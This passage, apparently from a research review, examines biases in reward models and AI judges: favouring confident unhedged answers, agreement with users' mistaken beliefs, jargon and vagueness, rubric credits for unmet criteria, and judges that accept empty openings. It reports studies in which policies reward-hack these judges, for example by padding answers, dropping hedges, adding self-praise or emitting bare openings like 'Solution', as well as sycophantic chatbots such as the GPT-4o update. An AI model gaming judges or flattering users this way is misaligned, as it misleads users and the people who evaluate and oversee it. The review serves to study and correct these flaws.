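If φ is 1 for a direct answer and 0 for a hedged one, true quality q rises with φ when the answer is correct and falls with φ when it is wrong. Wrong answers give the clearest evidence of bias, because an unbiased reward model that detects that the answer is wrong should always score the hedged version higher. Favoring the direct version even half the time would be an error.

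### Hedged answers in five reward models

Fein and colleagues ran this test on the five reward models from their length experiments. Each answer had a direct version beginning "The answer is" and a hedged version beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong options) and BigBench (a varied set of tasks).

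The first four numeric columns give the share of pairs in which a hedged wrong answer scored higher than the same wrong answer stated directly. The last column gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
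| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |

The direct wrong answer had the advantage in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and dataset. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On GSM8K, all five models did worse than chance, preferring the hedged correct answer to the direct wrong one in only 25 to 47% of pairs. DeBERTa's accuracy fell least, but it was already only about 50% without hedges.

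The exception is AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where its preferences depended on whether it could answer the question. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one 85% of the time when it ranked the direct answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it ranked them wrongly. This is roughly how a reward model should behave if it is uncertain about some answers. On GSM8K, the same model preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time in both cases.

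The test used only one hedge, and other wordings might have a weaker effect. The hedge also makes the answer a few words longer, which could have lowered its scores from the four newer models, since they gave lower scores to stretched maths solutions. But DeBERTa tends to reward length and still scored the hedged wrong answers lower in most pairs, so length can't explain the whole result.

### Stated levels of confidence

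In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. They then compared the result with whether the reward model had ranked the correct answer first when no label was added. If a reward model's preference for confidence reflected its own reliability, it would favour high confidence mainly on questions it got right.

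The rank correlation between the preferred level and correctness was 0.00 for DeBERTa, 0.07 and 0.18 for the two Skywork models based on Qwen, 0.27 for AllenAI's model and 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model. A low correlation means that the preferred level has little to do with correctness, but it doesn't show which level the model usually prefers. Skywork's Llama model had the highest correlation but also the second-largest fall in accuracy from hedging, so a model that does relatively well on one test may do poorly on the other.

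In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench and attached a random confidence score to each, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, every reward model they tested tended to prefer the more confident copy, though by varying amounts. The preference held even for answers that the benchmark marks as worse. It was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score, so the request caused part of the effect.

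Leng and colleagues also tested whether this preference makes policies overconfident. They trained a Llama 3 8B policy with PPO on prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One run used an ordinary reward model, and another used the same reward model after extra training to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The table gives the policy's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, when it answered without showing its reasoning.

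| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Object counting | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Professional exams | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Training with the ordinary reward model increased the error on five of the six datasets, and training with the retrained one reduced it on all six. Both runs used the same prompts, so the reward model is the likely cause of the difference. After training with the ordinary reward model, the policy's stated confidence also gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right. Right answers had higher stated confidence than wrong ones 50 to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance, compared with 52 to 61% before training.

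However, PPO does not always make calibration worse. When none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, calibration error fell on four of the six datasets, partly because the policy became more accurate on them. PPO worsened calibration most clearly when the reward model scored the confidence statements themselves.

### Where the preference comes from

Human ratings are one likely source of this preference. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

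This correlation alone doesn't show a bias, because better answers may deserve a more assertive tone. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other fault.

The crowdworkers' error marks are stronger evidence. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a subset of the answers and found that crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Labels based on such judgements would train a reward model to give higher scores to answers with a confident tone.

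Zhou and colleagues found the same bias in the preference data used to train language models, where human labellers tended to mark down expressions of uncertainty. Language models used as judges may have a stronger bias than people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the judges tested marked down answers with phrases about certainty, especially phrases expressing doubt. It also suggests that human judges may not react the same way. If so, labels from AI judges could add to the bias that reward models learn from people.

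A reward model could also learn this preference from accurate labels. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. Hedging is therefore useful evidence of an error when a reward model can't tell whether an answer is right, but it stops being useful once the policy learns to leave out hedges. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the bias comes from accurate labels, but this could affect any reward model trained on such answers, whatever its base model.

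### Why an ensemble is unlikely to disagree

On maths problems, the five reward models differed on length, but all favoured confident answers. In the table on hedges, the shares of GSM8K pairs in which each model preferred the hedged wrong answer add up to 38%. If all five scored the same pairs, no model preferred the hedged version in at least 62% of them. Excluding DeBERTa raises this minimum to 89%.

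Taking the minimum score would not reliably protect against confident wrong answers in those pairs, because no member scores the direct version lower. AllenAI's model could help on questions like those in PlausibleQA, but only if its score were the lowest. These shares don't include score margins, so they can't show how much a penalty for disagreement would help.

The preference also appears in reward models other than these five. Leng and colleagues tested ArmoRM, which had no preference for lists but still favoured high confidence. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists confidence, length and formatting among the superficial features that reward models can favour.

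The preference can reverse under a different scoring method, however. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to describe images, using a judge that compares the claims in different captions. The policy can gain by being vague, because a vague claim is harder to fault. The method therefore penalizes hedging, cutting the reward by about 10% for each uncertain phrase beyond a quota that increases with caption length. Without the penalty, such a judge might disagree with ordinary reward models about hedges, but it would bring the opposite error into the ensemble.

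### What the policy gains and what users lose

A policy can easily raise its score by dropping hedges, because this takes no extra knowledge and works on right and wrong answers alike. Suppose an ensemble scores a direct answer half a point higher than a hedged one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the direct version by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. If the starting policy hedged 90% of its answers to a hard question, the optimal policy would hedge about 6%. The starting policy would have few hedges to lose on an easy question where it hedged 10% of its answers. So if the starting policy hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, most of the hedges it loses will be on the questions where they are most useful.

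The policy also doesn't need to add phrases such as "I'm certain". Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues relied on plain statements almost as often as on statements that explicitly claimed certainty, nearly 90% of the time in both cases.

The effect on users depends on p, the probability that the answer is right. With the points and rates of reliance given earlier, a direct answer scores 0.9(2p − 1) on average and a hedged one 0.1(2p − 1). At p = 0.9, dropping the hedge raises the average from 0.08 to 0.72. At p = 0.3, it lowers the average from −0.04 to −0.36, and the loss grows as p falls further. If a wrong answer loses four points instead of one, as it might in medicine, dropping the hedge hurts users whenever p is below 0.8.

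Sadi and colleagues found that current models did not hedge in 75% of their wrong answers. Of the questions they tried to answer, the models got 57% of the specialist ones and 34% of the general ones wrong. If 75% of the wrong answers in each group lacked a hedge, users would receive unhedged wrong answers to about 43% of these specialist questions and about 26% of the general ones. Removing a key detail from the question raised the error rate from 39% to 52%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22% to 27%, which could be due to chance. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the study did not test whether reward models had caused the overconfidence.

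People don't fully correct for overconfident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. In one scored, 50-question version of the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the AI gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20. Participants scored lower than with a well-calibrated AI, and still did on the last 30 questions, even though the AI's wording was by then a reliable guide to whether it was right.

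## Preference for agreement with the user

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Here the word means only the credit a reward model gives an answer for agreeing with what the user has said, beyond what the answer's content deserves. Elsewhere, it can also cover praise, reassurance and backing down under pressure.

Let φ be 1 when an answer agrees with the user and 0 when it doesn't. True quality rises with φ when the user is right and falls when the user is wrong. The user's opinion is evidence, so a reward model that can't solve a problem may reasonably give that opinion some weight. The error is clearest when a reward model ranks the correct answer first if the user gives no opinion, but ranks a wrong answer first because the user suggested it.

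### What labellers rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy partly to human preference data. They found it in all five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower a chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%.

The researchers then had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression used these comparisons to predict which answer the labellers had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Other things being equal, labellers favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features.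 The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

Claude 2's reward model was trained partly on these data. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the effect of agreement, because the researchers had picked the persuasive answer from 4,096 drafts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

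People made similar mistakes. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of persuasive and explained answers. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

In another test, a policy instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and a reward model selected one. An ideal reward model, which always prefers a truthful answer, would have selected a sycophantic one for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, because no truthful answer was available. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic answer for about 75% of them.

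### From labels to policies

Optimization sometimes reduced sycophancy. Ordinary best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model and up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to change an answer to suit the user or repeat the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give biased feedback on their arguments.

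Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a reason for such mixed results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. Mild optimization makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the corrections, and rarer if they score lower. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Under harder optimization, the highest scores matter more than the averages, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even when corrections score higher on average.

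The paper also works out when labels produce such a gap. Let P be the probability that labellers prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correction. If the reward model fits the labellers' choices exactly, the gap in average score has the same sign as

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)),

taken over pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. B can be negative even if labellers choose agreement more often than not. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer with probability 60% in nine pairs out of ten, and with probability 1% in the tenth, where it is outrageous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but B is about −0.09, because one strong rejection outweighs many mild preferences. When B is positive, every ensemble member that fits these labels will favour agreement on average, whatever its seed.

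Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this rate was similar across reward models with different architectures. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Similar rates don't prove that the reward models failed on the same prompts, which is the most important question for an ensemble.

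### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference labels may not be the main source of sycophancy in finished chatbots. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy in three families of open models at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, every family had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

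The labels still favoured agreement. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with sycophancy, and in all three families the preferred answers matched it more closely than the rejected ones did. Many of the example answers came from commercial models that had also been through preference training. All three families learned preferences from fixed pairs of answers, using DPO or a similar method, so the results don't show what happens when a policy optimizes hard against a reward model.

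In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Models that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training dropped answers this way. Yang and colleagues found that even pretrained models often did so on a similar test, so the two findings conflict on how much pretraining contributes.

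Neither paper tested reward models, but developers build reward models from language models like these. Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit other biases from their base models. If they also inherit a preference for agreement with the user, better labels alone may not remove it, and ensemble members with the same base model would share it.

### A wrong suggestion in five reward models

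Fein and colleagues measured sycophancy in the five reward models they tested for length and hedging. They added a user's suggested answer to each question and kept only the questions on which the model had ranked the correct answer first without a suggestion. The table gives the share of these questions on which the model then ranked the suggested answer first.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
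|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. All five scored well above 0% in the first, although each had ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions before the user suggested an answer. DeBERTa ranked the user's answer first about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. AllenAI's model accepted almost every correct suggestion, but also most of the wrong ones.

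Some of these changes may be noise from adding any text to the question. Four of the models dropped the correct answer in 4 to 40% of cases even when the user endorsed it. Noise of that size can't explain most of the errors in the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models or in AllenAI's model.

The preference for agreement may be more widespread than the first column suggests, because a wrong answer ranks first only if its credit for agreement exceeds the correct answer's lead. If the correct answer would otherwise lead by 3 points and agreement is worth 2, the slope is positive but the ranking doesn't change. On a question where the lead is only 1 point, the same slope reverses the ranking.

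An ensemble has a better chance of catching this error than it did with hedges on maths problems, where all five models favoured the confident wrong answer in most cases. On the questions that Skywork's Qwen 8B model got right unaided, it still ranked the correct answer first 76% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one, so all five models can have failed together on at most 24% of those questions. A cautious aggregation rule might use that disagreement, but a simple majority of the five could still favour the user's wrong answer on many questions. The five models' error rates ranged from 25 to 87% on the maths questions and from 12 to 58% on PlausibleQA.

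### Why removing one direction did not work

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference from inside the reward models. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for answers that agreed with a user's suggestion, did the same for answers that disagreed, and took the difference. This gives a direction, p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each list h that lies along p:

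h_new = h − (p · h) p.

Removing this direction reduced wrong agreement by only about 6 percentage points, averaged over the five models and four datasets, which suggests that the reward model's credit for agreement does not depend on this direction alone. Helpful agreement, measured on questions that the reward model got wrong unaided and the user got right, fell by about 24 points.

Skywork's Qwen 8B model showed this trade-off on the BigBench questions. Its rate of wrong agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its rate of helpful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Results were worse for AllenAI's model on maths, where wrong agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

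The method fails largely because the direction separates agreement from disagreement rather than correct answers from incorrect ones. Answers that repeat the user's suggestion have φ = 1 whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so subtracting the credit for agreement penalizes both. A better correction would apply only when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind, but using it requires recognizing false beliefs, and a reward model that can't answer the question has little basis for doing so.

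This account doesn't explain why wrong agreement rose in AllenAI's model. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals in the activations, so no single direction isolates the error. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that different sycophantic behaviours in language models are causally separate. If reward models also have several mechanisms for sycophancy, removing one direction would leave some in place.

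### When people share the preference

Factual questions can be checked against known answers, but many conversations are about opinions. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery using 100 questions that expressed a view, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Their reward models preferred the more flattering answer about as often as people did. The commercial judges preferred it in about 75 to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. The flattering answers could include praise as well as agreement, so these figures don't measure agreement alone.

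The reward models look almost unbiased by this measure, but their preferences often differed from people's on individual pairs. Their miscalibration was 40.6%, not far below the 50% that random choices would give. Retraining them to give flattering answers lower scores raised miscalibration to 44.4%, because the original models had favored flattering answers no more than people did.

Even perfect agreement with people would not rule out an error. Suppose people's votes also give agreement unjustified credit, with slope b_h. Comparing a reward model with the votes then measures

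b_m − b_h,

not b_m. If both slopes are 0.5, the measured bias is zero. Reward models learn to imitate human choices, so the two slopes may well be similar. This is the downward bias that Afrin and Shihab describe for anchors that share the members' mistakes. The gap of 25 to 35 points between judges and people therefore measures only how much more the judges favoured flattery. If people favour it too much, the judges' full error is larger.

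Combining the preferences of more people, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, helps only when most of them are right. If five people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the truthful answer, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, as might happen with a popular misconception, that falls to 32%. Adding voters makes the labels more consistent in both cases, but in the second case it also makes them less accurate.

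Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief the prompt expresses. They did not test this conjecture, which would apply to chatbot users who rate replies in their own conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

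According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

In a weighted mean of reward signals, changing only the weights can make training encourage agreement instead of discouraging it. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal has a slope of −0.5 on agreement and the user ratings have a slope of 1.0. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined slope is −0.2, so training discourages agreement. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the combined slope to 0.1, so training encourages it.

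If OpenAI's explanation is right, the case shows that combining several signals doesn't prevent sycophancy when the signal that opposes it has too little weight. It is not an example of an error shared by every member of an ensemble, since the primary signal apparently opposed sycophancy. The signals also covered different aims, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers, whereas the ensembles tested by Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues combined several estimates of the same quantity. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights, the formula or an experiment that removed one change at a time.

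The shared error was in the checks before release. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but their approval was open to the same bias as the thumbs-up ratings used in training. Standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

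## Preference for surface features of helpfulness

Reward models and judges also reward answers that look expert, thorough or well reasoned but are no more useful than plainer ones. The table gives an example of each feature in response to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Jargon | "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis." |
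| Vagueness | "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being." |
| Apparent completeness | "It helps the heart, bones, sleep, mood, memory and immune system." |
| Familiar style | "Certainly! Here are some key benefits to consider." |
| Empty signs of reasoning | "Let's solve this problem step by step," with nothing after it |

### Jargon and vague claims

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon and vagueness with edited pairs, as they did for length and structure. GPT-4o made an answer vague by mentioning many aspects of the topic without explaining any. It made the specific version by explaining one aspect in depth at about the same length.

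The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, also much more often than people did. Miscalibration was above 50% for both features, higher than for the other three.

The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs. This near-even split is still an error, because people preferred that version in only 20.9% of pairs. Two unrelated sets of choices with these rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models predicted people's choices no better than chance.

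The preference for jargon may come from the training data. When only one answer in a Skywork comparison contained jargon, labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Experts use technical terms, so jargon may accompany better answers in ordinary data, but it adds nothing in the edited pairs.

On average across the five features, the amount of a feature in an edited answer correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. People disliked some of the features, such as padding, but often liked structure, so these averages describe a general tendency and not any single feature.

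Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that labellers penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Suppose an answer makes four specific claims, each with a 10% chance of containing a mistake the labeller would catch. The labeller will find at least one mistake in 34% of such answers. Vague claims like "exercise supports health" are almost never wrong, so the labeller has little to object to, even though the user learns less.

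The vagueness result has two weaknesses. First, the questions were mostly about language-processing research, so three of the researchers did the voting, and they knew what the study was testing. Second, formatting may account for part of the effect, because these reward models strongly prefer structure. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer sorts its claims under eight headings, while the specific one is in prose. Adding commercial judges to an ensemble would probably not offset the error, since vagueness was one of the two features on which they differed most from people.

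### Credit for requirements that an answer does not meet

A rubric should make it harder to reward an answer for looking complete, because the judge has to check each requirement separately. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge credits:

r = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 otherwise.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers with the same rubrics, without influencing the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share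 that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel on untrained model's answers | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

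In medicine, the judges' ordinary error rates roughly explain where these shares started. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. Those answers really met about 25% of the criteria, so a judge with these error rates would credit about 28.5%, and about 36% of those credits would be wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%, which is within the range its share stayed in throughout training. So the policy seems to have found many new ways to exploit the weak judge and few to exploit the strong one. In science, the calculation gives lower shares than the researchers measured, so it is only a rough guide.

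Scores on HealthBench, a separate test, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and kept its gains. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak medical judge, showed the same rise of about 25 points in wrong credits. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

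### The same mistakes from a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits and had a smaller related model sort the descriptions into three types. One criterion in their data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

In 36% of cases, the judge credited a compound requirement when the answer met only part of it, for instance by mentioning the increase but not the dilution. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. An answer might say that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge would credit it with giving the reason. In the other 29%, the judge credited an answer that only matched the topic, such as a general remark that pregnancy changes the blood.

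GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. These proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of marking with rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. The instructions already told the judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so clearer instructions may not help much.

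This doesn't prove that the two judges would fail together in an ensemble. Both come from OpenAI and made the same kinds of mistake, but each marked answers from a policy trained against it, so the mistakes were not necessarily on the same answers. All three panel members rejected every credit in the count, so adding any one of them and taking the minimum on each criterion would have blocked these mistakes. The count excludes wrong credits that at least one panel member would also have given, so it doesn't measure how many errors the training judge shares with the panel.

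### When every judge uses the same rubric

Judges from different companies still share an error if it lies in the rubric they all use. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final medical policy, which was trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel's three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

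The panel also rated the answers without the rubric, on seven-point scales. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model. In Afrin and Shihab's terms, whatever the rubric omits belongs to the common error c.

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including specific content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding mistakes or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Over training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

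The judges' instructions may have contributed to the reversal. Judges working without the rubric had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, and to rate conciseness before overall quality. This can explain some of the preference for the untrained model, though the trained model's extra false claims are a real fault. On HealthBench, where criteria about avoiding faults carry 22.5% of the weight, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test it by changing the rubrics.

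*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to how the rubric's criteria are added up. After training on medical rubrics, a small Qwen model scored higher on HealthBench (32.1, up from 26.6) but lower on separate criteria written by physicians (26.0, down from 54.1). When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

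The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while a paraphrase raised it by 1.0. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points. A policy can therefore omit that recommendation and still increase its reward by adding a few terms.

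To test this explanation, they kept the criteria word for word but gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. The score on the physicians' criteria was then 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. Adding up criteria therefore explains part of the loss, but most of it remained, so the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues point to may also contribute.

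The reversal doesn't happen in every domain. Without a rubric, both judges in this experiment preferred the trained policy in writing and dialogue. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1%.

An answer can also include a claim that it is complete. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, sycophancy and verbosity among the ways to exploit rubric judges. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier case in which policies added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

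### Familiar writing styles

Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of a particular language model's style by taking the log-probability per byte that the model assigned to the answer and subtracting the median for the other nine language models. Subtracting the median removes the effect of text to which all the models assign high probability, such as common phrases.

The researchers calculated the correlation between style and reward rank for 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts. Squaring a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style. The average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to about 1%, and the strongest ones, between 0.2 and 0.4, correspond to 4 to 16%. The correlations remained when the researchers changed the statistic, the way they adjusted for length, and the set of language models.

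Even a weak correlation can matter when a policy selects from many answers. If score and style follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, the highest-scoring of 64 answers will average about 0.7 standard deviations further toward the favoured style. At a correlation of 0.1, the shift is about 0.2. These estimates assume that the correlation also holds among answers to the same prompt, but Fein and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts. Correlations with length shrank considerably when they measured them within prompts, and the same could happen with style.

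Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from relatives of their own base model slightly higher. Mixing base models in an ensemble should offset that effect, but it should not offset the shared preference for the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The measure requires token probabilities, so the researchers could not test the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

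### Openings with no reasoning after them

Some judges mark responses as correct even when they contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the error.

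The researchers then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, from single punctuation marks to stock openings in four languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them on three sets of maths problems, and the average across those and two general datasets.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
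| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

Every judge in the table made this error, but how much an ensemble would help depends a lot on its members. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B must both have accepted at least 71% of the empty responses, so requiring both to agree would give little protection. Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 had their worst results on different datasets, and both can have accepted the same response at most about 3% of the time on average. A policy would learn to use whichever response works best, but both judges can have accepted even that response on at most about 15% of the problems in any dataset. The minimum rule can therefore work well for this pair.

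Asking one judge several times is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts, which lowered the acceptance rate of Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the 72B model's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, but it helped much less on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question. Larger judges were not consistently safer than smaller ones.

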